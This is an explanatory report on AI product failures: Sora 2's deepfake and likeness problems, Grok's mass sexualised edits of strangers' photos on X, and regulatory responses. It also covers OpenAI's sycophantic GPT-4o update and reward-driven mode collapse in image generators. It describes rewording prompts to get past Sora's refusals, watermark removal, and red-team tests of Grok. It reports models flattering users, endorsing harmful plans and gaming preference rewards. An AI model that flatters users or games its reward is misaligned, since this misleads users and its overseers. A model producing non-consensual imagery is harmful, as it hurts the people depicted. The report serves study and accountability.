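An OpenAI spokesperson told NewsGuard that the company's policies prohibit misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud, and that it acts when it detects misuse. Whether a video breaks that rule depends partly on how someone uses it afterward. At launch, OpenAI had acknowledged that classifiers could not easily detect some deceptive content and that it would rely partly on marks of origin instead. The NewsGuard result therefore mainly exposed a category that OpenAI had not publicly tested and a policy choice to leave part of the problem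 to labels. Missed detections probably contributed, since Sora at first refused five of the 16 claims but made the videos after the wording was changed.

In a separate test, NewsGuard found a clearer case of Sora failing to detect a prohibited request. Sora refused to show Ukraine's president when analysts named him, but produced a man resembling him when they described his role instead. This broke OpenAI's rule on public figures. Five days later, the request describing his role failed on several accounts, so OpenAI may have fixed the fault. Similar attempts to depict Donald Trump and Elon Musk also failed.

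Scroll.media's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Is Being Used to Create Anti-Ukrainian Deepfakes* reported that NBC News found a video with a Sora watermark that appeared to show a Ukrainian soldier being shot in the head. OpenAI prohibited graphic violence, so if Sora made the video, it was also a missed detection. Violence had the lowest recall in OpenAI's test.

### Martin Luther King Jr. and other real people

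Sora users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a shop, fleeing the police and making racist remarks. King's estate called the videos disrespectful, and on 16 October 2025 the estate and OpenAI announced that OpenAI had paused depictions of him.

OpenAI had chosen to allow videos of King, rather than simply failing to recognise him in its checks. A tester for Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found that Sora refused to show several living public figures but readily depicted King, John F. Kennedy and the children's television presenter Fred Rogers. OpenAI defended this distinction, telling Michigan Public and other outlets that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures. In the system card, however, it had announced a block on public figures without mentioning an exception for the dead.

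A general ban would have blocked history lessons and satire as well as abuse. But a consent system cannot protect people who died before it existed, and OpenAI had not initially given their families an equivalent right. King's daughter Bernice argued that many of the videos were "foolishness" that did not qualify as free speech. She also pointed out that many American states let heirs control the commercial use of a dead person's likeness (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr*).

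OpenAI responded by letting estates ask it to exclude a person from Sora videos. Sora could still depict dead people unless someone acting for them objected, although living people had to opt in. The company did not explain how it would decide who counted as a historical figure. AP (2026) reported that OpenAI had restricted videos of public figures, including King, Rogers and Michael Jackson, only after an outcry from estates and an actors' union.

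The living actor Bryan Cranston also complained that Sora had reproduced his likeness without permission. OpenAI's rules already required consent, so its safeguards seem to have failed to detect the violation. In Combs, *Innovation or digital deception?*, the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles criticised the company for not publishing a benchmark of how well it protected people's likenesses. The only published score for videos with a likeness covers sexual content, so it would not have revealed the problem Cranston reported.

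### Copyrighted characters

OpenAI initially let users generate copyrighted characters unless the owners opted out. People made videos with characters from *SpongeBob SquarePants*, *Rick and Morty* and *Dragon Ball Z*, and talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out, according to Cartoon Brew. The launch policy allowed these videos, so a better classifier would not have prevented them.

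In *Sora update #1*, published soon afterwards, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, promised rightsholders more detailed control, similar to the opt-in rule for people's likenesses. He wrote that many owners liked the idea of "interactive fan fiction" but wanted to decide how, or whether, people could use their characters. OpenAI also planned to share revenue with those who took part. He said the company had discussed these questions at length before launch but could learn more from a product in use.

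The change made a previously permitted video a violation, even though neither the model nor the video had changed. Altman warned that some forbidden characters would still get through while OpenAI improved its checks, and under the new rule those would be missed detections.

Combs also reported Altman's broader defence of releasing Sora 2 and adjusting it quickly. Altman expected the internet to fill with fake videos of people and thought society would benefit from getting used to them. Viewers may benefit, but this does little to help the people whose faces and work are used in the videos without their permission.

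### Watermarks and metadata

OpenAI relied on marks of origin for deceptive videos that its filters could not recognise. These marks work in different ways and fail for different reasons:

| Mark | What it provides | What removes or weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark | A moving Sora logo, later with the creator's name | Cropping or editing |
| C2PA metadata | A signed record of the file's origin and history | Uploading, file conversion, resizing or screenshots |
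| SynthID watermark | A hidden signal in the image or sound | Compression, cropping, noise, heavy editing or very short audio clips |

Viewers can check a visible watermark without special software, but they have to notice it and know what it means. NewsGuard's analysts removed Sora's watermark in about four minutes with a free online tool, which left some blurring. Three Sora videos of police supposedly arresting Antifa protesters gained millions of views with the watermark visible, and many viewers still appeared to believe them.

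C2PA metadata is a more detailed record that the generating service signs and ties to the file, so software can detect if someone has altered either. The signature makes the record hard to forge but does not stop anyone from deleting it. Social media platforms often delete it without intending to deceive. In a Washington Post test described in the AI Incident Database, all eight platforms stripped the metadata from an AI video. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was synthetic, and it put the notice in the video's description.

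Labelling later improved on some platforms. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* summarises a March 2026 Indicator study in which LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled every tested image and video from OpenAI's models. Other platforms still had large gaps in their labelling.

The generating service also has to apply the marks consistently. OpenAI said that all Sora videos contained C2PA metadata, but *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, which reports one person's test, found it only in videos downloaded without the visible watermark. OpenAI also changed its description of the visible watermark's coverage from "all outputs" at launch to "many outputs" in March 2026.

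An invisible watermark such as SynthID makes small changes to the pixels or sound that a detector can recognise. Because the signal is part of the content, it can survive a screenshot that would remove the metadata. A watermark carries less information than metadata, so OpenAI uses both. The company added SynthID to its images on 19 May 2026 and to supported audio on 31 July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). In October it began extending its marks to text in the European Union to comply with the EU's AI Act. Sora's app had already closed before the May announcement.

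OpenAI also released a public tool that checks images, and later audio, for its metadata and SynthID marks. A positive result indicates that OpenAI's tools generated or exported the file, but not that the content is accurate or that the people in it consented. A negative result proves little, because the marks may be missing or damaged, or the file may come from another company's generator. For Sora, OpenAI also kept internal search tools that could match a video or its sound to the company's own output, even after someone had removed the marks, but outsiders could not use these tools.

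### Why Sora closed

On 24 March 2026, one day after loosening the rule on photographs of people, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora. The app and website closed on 26 April, and the company scheduled developer access to end on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

OpenAI said that it was narrowing its focus as demand for computing grew, and that Sora's researchers would continue work on simulating the physical world for robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora used a lot of computing when leading AI companies were short of it. Altman later said that OpenAI needed to focus its computing and product capacity on automated researchers and companies, according to Business Today's *‘I felt terrible,’ said OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on killing Sora* (2026). Downloads had also fallen 45% by January, but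 OpenAI did not attribute the closure to this or to safety problems.

In October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the model might return. According to 杨's (2026) Chinese summary, *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, OpenAI was negotiating with a start-up that wanted to turn Sora into a professional film-making tool. The start-up's founders include Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora's research. The companies had not agreed on terms, including whether the start-up would receive the model itself. If it does, it will need its own checks on prompts, finished videos and consent, because most of Sora's safeguards were part of the service that OpenAI closed.

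## Grok's image editing on X

OpenAI at least tried to check whether real people had agreed to appear in Sora videos. The social network X and the AI company xAI, both controlled by Elon Musk, had no such process when X users began using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of strangers to remove their clothes. By early January 2026, Grok had publicly posted millions of sexualised images, mostly of women.

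*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, is the fullest account of what went wrong. The commissioner investigated both companies under PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, using their written answers and public sources.

### How the feature grew

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
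| August 2024 | Grok starts generating images inside X, using another company's model |
| December 2024 | xAI switches to its own image model, Aurora |
| March 2025 | The @Grok account on X starts generating images, and about a month later it also edits them |
| July 2025 | Grok Imagine replaces Aurora and preserves faces better when editing |
| 23–24 December 2025 | An "Edit Image" button appears on pictures on X, including other people's |
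| 28 December 2025 | The companies become aware of the abuse and start investigating |
| 8 January 2026 | xAI restricts the @Grok account |
| 14 January 2026 | xAI applies the same restrictions to Grok's other two routes, by its own account |

People could use the image tools through the chatbot inside X, through Grok's own app or website, or by mentioning @Grok in a public thread. @Grok replied much like any other account and posted its pictures in the thread by default. When people used the chatbot, app or website, nobody else saw the picture unless the user shared it.

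A user who clicked the new button on somebody's picture went to Grok's website, edited the picture there privately, and could then download it or post it on X. But most of the abuse that caused alarm came through @Grok, which had been able to edit photographs for about eight months. According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, requests to undress people increased throughout December.

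The largest surge began on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from @Grok in the nine days before his posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many. The button had appeared a week earlier, so it cannot explain the surge alone, and Musk's publicity probably mattered at least as much.

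### Why public replies raised the risk

Tools for making fake nude images existed long before Grok. A user normally had to find a specialised site, upload a saved photograph and then choose where to share the result. On X, a user needed only one short reply to a stranger's post to have Grok edit the photograph in it and publish the result beneath the original, where that person and their followers would see it. In AI Forensics' data, 95% of the posts mentioning @Grok were replies to other people's posts.

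Each published image also showed other users what @Grok would make and how to ask for it. People using a private tool have to discover this for themselves or find a forum that explains it.

The effect of these changes is easier to see if expected harm is written as a product:

expected harm = number of attempts × share that succeed × average harm per image

The July model increased the harm per image, because a more faithful likeness makes a fake more convincing. Public posting increased that harm further and encouraged more attempts, and the button made each attempt easier. The risk could therefore grow even if the filters stopped the same share of requests as before, and a test of the filters alone would not have detected it.

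xAI had also made the filters' job harder. In August 2025 it introduced a "Spicy Mode" on Grok's website that allowed adult content, including full nudity. A service that bans all nudity can block any nude picture it detects. If it allows some, it also has to determine whether the picture shows a real person and, as with Sora, whether that person consented.

### What the risk assessments left out

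A privacy impact assessment describes how a product could harm people's privacy and what the organisation will do about it. The Canadian commissioner found that X's assessment covered only Aurora, the model that Grok Imagine replaced in July 2025. X did not add Grok Imagine until March 2026, after the scandal. X wrote in the updated version that the December incident "evidences the effectiveness" of its incident response protocol, but did not explain what the protocol involves. The commissioner did not agree that the response had been effective.

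xAI assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account. It argued that @Grok involved no new data processing, because the account only combined two existing services, making an image and posting it on X. The commissioner accepted the point about data processing but concluded that @Grok needed its own assessment, since everyone with access to a thread could see the result. This is the stronger argument. A picture that stays on one person's screen and a picture posted under the victim's own photograph may require identical processing, but they do very different amounts of damage.

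xAI had foreseen that somebody might use Grok to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Besides its filters, it relied on limiting how many requests people could make without logging in, so that it could trace offenders to an account and ban them. That might deter a few isolated offenders. It offered little protection on X, where anyone who addressed @Grok was already logged in. xAI did not consider that large numbers of users might make sexualised deepfakes, and it rated the periodic generation of such images a "low" risk given its safeguards.

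The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also required X to send the European Commission a risk report before deploying any Grok feature with a critical impact on the platform's risks, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The DSA requires the largest platforms to report on their risks every year as well, but Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. In one of them, X classified the spread of CSAM on its platform as a "low risk item". AI Forensics notes that X had acknowledged generative AI in general as a significant source of risk, which makes it harder to explain why X left out its own chatbot.

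Vergnolle also cites Washington Post reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small would have struggled to reassess three access routes each time the product changed.

### Counting the images

Because @Grok posted in public, outsiders could measure its output directly, which they can seldom do with an image generator. Three groups did so, with different definitions:

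| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images @Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million | No estimate |
| Images analysed | 525,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children | People in minimal attire |
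| Share | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | 3.0 million | No estimate |

The New York Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to classify them as sexual or not, and journalists checked a selection by hand. The second model was apparently OpenAI's moderation service, which the article links to. The images came from 1 to 7 January, and the newspaper applied the result to the full nine days.

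The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate, took a random sample of images and used AI to help classify them. It counted an image as sexualized if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid intended to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the count as 12,995 of 20,000 images, or 65%. In a random sample this large, chance could shift that figure by less than one percentage point either way, but misclassified images are a bigger source of uncertainty.

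Most of the difference between 1.8 million and 3 million probably comes from what each group counted. CCDH included men and children, and its definition covered swimwear, which a general classifier for sexual content may often not flag. The New York Times also described its estimate as conservative. CCDH has been in conflict with Musk, who sued it in 2023 over earlier research on X and lost in the trial court, but the newspaper's separate analysis supports the scale of CCDH's finding.

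CCDH's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children rests on 101 images in its sample. Given sampling error alone, the total could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Vergnolle describes all of these images as CSAM, but CCDH's category is wider and includes children in bikinis, so some may not meet the legal definition. CCDH took steps to avoid viewing illegal material, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports a higher share of young people, 2%, because it counted everyone who looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. AI Forensics used Google's Gemini to judge age.

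None of these totals separates non-consensual images from the rest. CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, so it could not tell whether an image began as a real photograph, whether that photograph was already sexualised, or whether the person had agreed. Musk's own bikini picture, for example, could have counted. Still, the large share of replies to other people's posts, and the women who publicly demanded that Grok's pictures of them be removed, suggest that people often had not consented. The commissioner took no position on the exact number but noted that the companies did not deny such images were present.

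The estimates also leave out images made privately with Grok's app and website. xAI told the commissioner that it had no reliable way to estimate how many harmful or non-consensual deepfakes people had made with them. X could report only that, by 6 March, it had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery after reports from users in Canada. That figure excludes reports from other countries and images that nobody reported. X also did not remove everything quickly, as 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still available on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

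### Evasion or ordinary requests

X and xAI told the commissioner that "adversarial users" had deliberately evaded Grok's safeguards with innocent-sounding words. AI Forensics, which had collected 50,000 requests to @Grok, reported that users did not need to evade the safeguards because simple requests worked.

Both accounts could be true of different images. xAI's rules prohibited pornographic depictions of a person's likeness, but a picture of a real woman in a bikini might not have broken that rule, so users may not have needed to evade any safeguards to get one. In mid-January X announced that @Grok would no longer make images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", which suggests that the earlier policy or filters had let many of them through. The policy was at least partly at fault for those images. Evasion is a more plausible explanation for explicit images that the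 rules already banned.

Even there, it is a weak defence. xAI's filters included keyword checks, which users can avoid by rewording a request, but xAI said it also filtered the finished images. Either that second filter missed many images or its rules allowed them.

Conger and colleagues found that after the new rule, @Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

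### Whether the restrictions worked

The restrictions had a clear effect on @Grok. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The number of images also fell, because X had limited @Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. Verified users, who pay for their status, made 22% of the images before that change and virtually all of them afterwards. If they kept making as many images as before, the lower share and the subscriber limit together would have reduced the number showing minimal attire by about 95%. AI Forensics still criticised X for charging for the capability instead of removing it.

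X claimed a smaller improvement, telling the commissioner in March that its measures had reduced "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. X may have measured a different period or set of images. It had also tightened its guidelines in January, so more images would count as violations, which would hide part of the improvement. The commissioner pointed out that X had not given the original number of violations, so nobody outside the company could tell how many remained.

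The evidence is much less favourable for the private ways of using Grok. xAI told the commissioner that on 14 January it had extended @Grok's restrictions to all users of Grok on X and of the separate app and website. But AI Forensics reported on 20 January that Grok could still generate sexualised images of people, and the New York Times reported on 22 January that the restrictions did not cover the app or website.

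Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* describes the most direct test. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave the chatbot photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked it to make sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They invented stories in which the person had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that the images would be used to degrade the person.

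In a second round on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 requests (67%). Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything, and with so few requests, the difference between rounds could easily be due to chance. Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven cases. In the other failures, it gave no response, returned a generic error or showed a different, apparently invented person, so it is unclear how many were deliberate blocks.

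Grok often complied even when told that the person pictured had not consented. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and their test does not measure how often ordinary users made requests like theirs. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests every time, so an image service could have handled them safely with the technology available then. xAI could have run this test before launch. The legal limits on testing for CSAM do not prevent a company from testing edits of clothed photographs with adult volunteers.

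### The commissioner's conclusions

X and xAI argued that users are primarily responsible for the result because they choose the photograph and write the request. The commissioner rejected this, finding that the companies needed valid consent from the people shown because they had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. The commissioner recognised that checking consent might be impractical on an open platform, but concluded that this made strong safeguards more important. The commissioner found that the companies had broken Canadian law by failing to obtain consent and by using personal information for a purpose that a reasonable person would consider inappropriate.

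The commissioner also found the response too slow. The companies started investigating on 28 December but took more than ten days to introduce the main technical restrictions. CCDH's estimate of 3 million sexualised images covers 29 December to 8 January, almost exactly the period of this delay. During that time, the companies searched for violating posts, but @Grok kept producing new ones. They could have stopped these public replies at once by switching off image editing on that account while leaving the rest of Grok running.

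Later measures included better detection of requests to alter clothing and of images showing minors, closer real-time monitoring, and tighter limits on non-paying users. The commissioner welcomed these measures but found that the companies had not shown that they worked. The companies could test this by taking random samples of images from each route before and after each change and judging them all by one fixed definition.

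The commissioner recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show it was safe. They refused but accepted the other recommendations, including annual outside audits, and promised quarterly reports with statistics. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) acknowledges that the office cannot issue orders, and Canadian privacy law does not let it impose fines. The complaint remained unresolved in June 2026.

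### Ofcom and the European Commission

Some governments reacted within days. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January. Reuters later reported that Malaysia and the Philippines had lifted their blocks after X announced its restrictions. California's attorney general ordered the companies on 16 January to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent. The two largest European investigations have taken much longer.

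Ofcom, the British regulator, began investigating X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, states that the case remains open but now focuses on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom had also found that some accounts without verified ages could see pornography on X. It set this issue aside without ruling on it because X had fixed the problem and it was not directly related to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the remaining duties, it must publish provisional findings and let X respond. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom planned another update before the end of 2026.

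The European Commission opened its case on 26 January to determine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform. It had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle called the case a test of whether the DSA can work at all. Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports that in July the Commission accepted X's remedies for separate violations that had led to a €120 million fine in late 2025, before the Grok investigation began.

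The DSA covers online platforms and search engines, so it applies to Grok inside X, but according to AI Forensics it did not cover Grok's own website and app in January. It also does not cover most specialised nudification apps, as Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains. Pressure on X could therefore move the same capability to a service the DSA does not cover.

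### The EU ban on nudification tools

An amendment to the EU's AI Act closes part of this gap. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU that generate non-consensual intimate content or CSAM. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* says that national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

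The ban covers tools built for this purpose and, under the political agreement reached in May, systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). That could include a general image generator such as Grok, whether people use it on X or on its own website. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. Regulators will still have to decide how well a safeguard must work, and the Canadian commissioner could not get evidence from X and xAI of how well theirs worked. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

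Many of the images in the Grok estimates might fall outside the ban. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) describes the ban as covering realistic depictions, without the person's explicit consent, of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. A picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini may show neither. AI Forensics argued in January that laws limited to sexually explicit content miss much of the harm, including edits that put women in bikinis or remove a Muslim woman's hijab. A broader law would protect more people, but it would also require filters to classify images of ordinary clothing, where they are more likely to block acceptable edits.

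Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another prohibition when it had not yet enforced the DSA against X. Her argument is strongest for @Grok, which X already had to assess before launch, and weaker for independent apps and websites that the DSA does not cover. One day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge enforcement, but sites that exist only for nudification have little reason to add safeguards voluntarily. The Commission has started with the companies that lead people to these tools, asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to stop nudification apps from spreading through their services.

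## The ChatGPT update that flattered users

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, even in ordinary conversations. When someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, ChatGPT wrote them, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. The user did not have to evade any safeguards.

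Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, even wrong ones. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Filters for forbidden content do little to prevent this, because a reply such as "You're right, you should leave him" breaks no rule and may be good advice for another user.

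OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, finished on Friday and started withdrawing it on Monday.

### How a new reward upset the balance

OpenAI post-trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each answer. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. In the simplest arrangement, the developer gives each signal a weight and adds them up:

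total reward = (weight₁ × signal₁) + (weight₂ × signal₂) + …

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

For example, suppose a user with no savings asks whether to quit her job tomorrow and sell candles. A candid answer warns her about the money, and a flattering one calls the plan brave. The developer at first scores answers only for quality, then considers adding signals for user ratings and warmth. Each signal runs from 0 to 10.

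| Invented example | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 8 | 5 |
| User rating | 5 | 9 |
| Warmth | 6 | 8 |
| **Total reward** | | |
| Quality 100% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Quality 70%, user rating 30% | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| Quality 70%, warmth 30% | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| Quality 40%, user rating 30%, warmth 30% | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The candid answer still scores higher when the developer adds either signal alone, so testing the two changes separately would not reveal the problem. Adding both reduces the weight of quality to 40%, and the flattering answer then scores higher.

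Training then makes flattering answers more likely, and over thousands of prompts the model can learn a general habit of agreeing. It may also start to write answers more flattering than any that users have rated, and the reward signal is less reliable at predicting how users would react to these unfamiliar answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them instead of improving their answers.

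Ratings also come too early to capture some of the harm. The candle seller may give a thumbs-up within seconds but not run out of money for months. OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI believes user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

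### Why the update passed its tests

OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of prompts covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing the results with those for the old version. These users seemed to like the update. Expert staff also talked to the model, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

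No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The expert testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable results and released the update because users had responded well. It later called the decision "the wrong call".

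The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. It was weaker evidence than it appeared because OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn good ratings, so good ratings in the test mainly showed that the training had worked. The automated red-teaming system ADVPIE had a similar weakness when the same model guided its search and judged the results.

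A company cannot stop an update every time a tester vaguely senses a problem, but it can measure the suspected fault. As with Gemini's pictures of people, a few dozen well-chosen prompts would probably have exposed this one. For example, testers could have described bad plans to the old and new versions and counted how often each endorsed them.

### The rollback and the new launch rules

OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's hidden system message, which quickly reduced much of the harm but left the model itself unchanged. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, so a few days of bad advice could affect many people.

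OpenAI could withdraw the model because it ran on the company's own servers. Staged release is meant to limit the damage further by giving a new version to a few people first and expanding access only if the results are good. The A/B test was such a stage, but it did not measure flattery.

The company therefore promised to treat hallucination (making up facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations in future.

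These rules still require someone to decide which evidence to trust. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August 2026 update to ChatGPT, reports tests in which a simulated user holds a long, difficult conversation with the model. On self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. A trial with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies, and OpenAI released the update and promised to investigate the discrepancy. This trial was more informative than the one in 2025 because OpenAI looked for bad replies as well as popular ones. But conversations about self-harm are a small share of ordinary use, so a trial must be large to detect a decline. The card has no separate section on sycophancy.

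OpenAI has also introduced staged access inside the company, mainly because of the risk of cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as intended, and go through a period of restricted use before staff could widely use it as a coding agent.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures sycophancy in real use. The company sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automated grader checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position under pressure, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

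It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude often sided with the user against a partner after hearing only one side. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's advice and 9% when they did not.

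Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships for training. The model gave two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. The reward therefore depended on those principles instead of the user's approval.

To test the result, Anthropic gave new models the beginnings of real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. The new model had to continue as if it had written the earlier replies itself, which makes it harder to change its behaviour. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic had changed many other things between the two models, so it cannot attribute the improvement to the new training data. A Claude model graded the replies, and people checked only a small subset of its judgements.

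Other ways of measuring sycophancy can give very different figures. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which asking "are you sure?" made ten models change 46% of their answers on average. It also cites evidence that a model's measured sycophancy changes substantially when users phrase a claim as a question. Anthropic's 9% is therefore most useful for comparing topics and versions of Claude under the same grader.

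### When image generators chase a preference score

Developers also post-train image generators on human preferences. People choose between pairs of pictures, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. A common method gives each picture a score such that:

probability that people prefer A to B = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ converts the difference to a probability, as it does in a linear probe. The generator then trains to raise its pictures' scores, and can drift towards whatever the reward model overvalues.

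Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured what this does to variety. They trained the image generator FLUX.1 Dev on a widely used preference score, HPS-v2.1, with several existing methods and one of their own. They then used 3,200 prompts that explicitly asked for different faces, artistic styles, layouts, and lighting or colour. These are the results for the existing method that raised the preference score most, Flow-GRPO, and for their own:

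| Measure | Original FLUX | Flow-GRPO | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| Coverage of artistic styles | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.253 |
| Variety of layout | 0.563 | 0.389 | 0.636 |
| Variety of lighting and colour | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.412 |
| Similarity of faces (lower is better) | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Accuracy in following prompts | 0.663 | 0.517 | 0.636 |

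Flow-GRPO raised the preference score by 18% but reduced style coverage by 75%. The trained model produced nearly identical faces for prompts that asked for different people, and did not follow requests for black-and-white images. A developer who tracked only the preference score would have seen steady improvement.

The researchers traced the problem to the reward model's bias towards smooth, glossy pictures. It gave a high score to an oily, elaborate picture even though the prompt had asked for minimalism. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt before scoring lowered this inflated score. Their remedy replaces such hand-picked words with a learned correction. With the generator frozen, they train a list of numbers, b, that shifts the reward model's representation of the prompt, e:

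corrected prompt = e₋ + 1.5 × (e₊ − e₋)

where e₊ and e₋ are e + b and e − b, rescaled to a standard length. They then freeze b and train the generator on the corrected score. This gave a smaller rise in the original preference score but more variety than FLUX had before training. Prompt accuracy recovered most of its loss but stayed slightly below the original. Chen and colleagues designed both the remedy and the variety test, though people in their user study also preferred its pictures.

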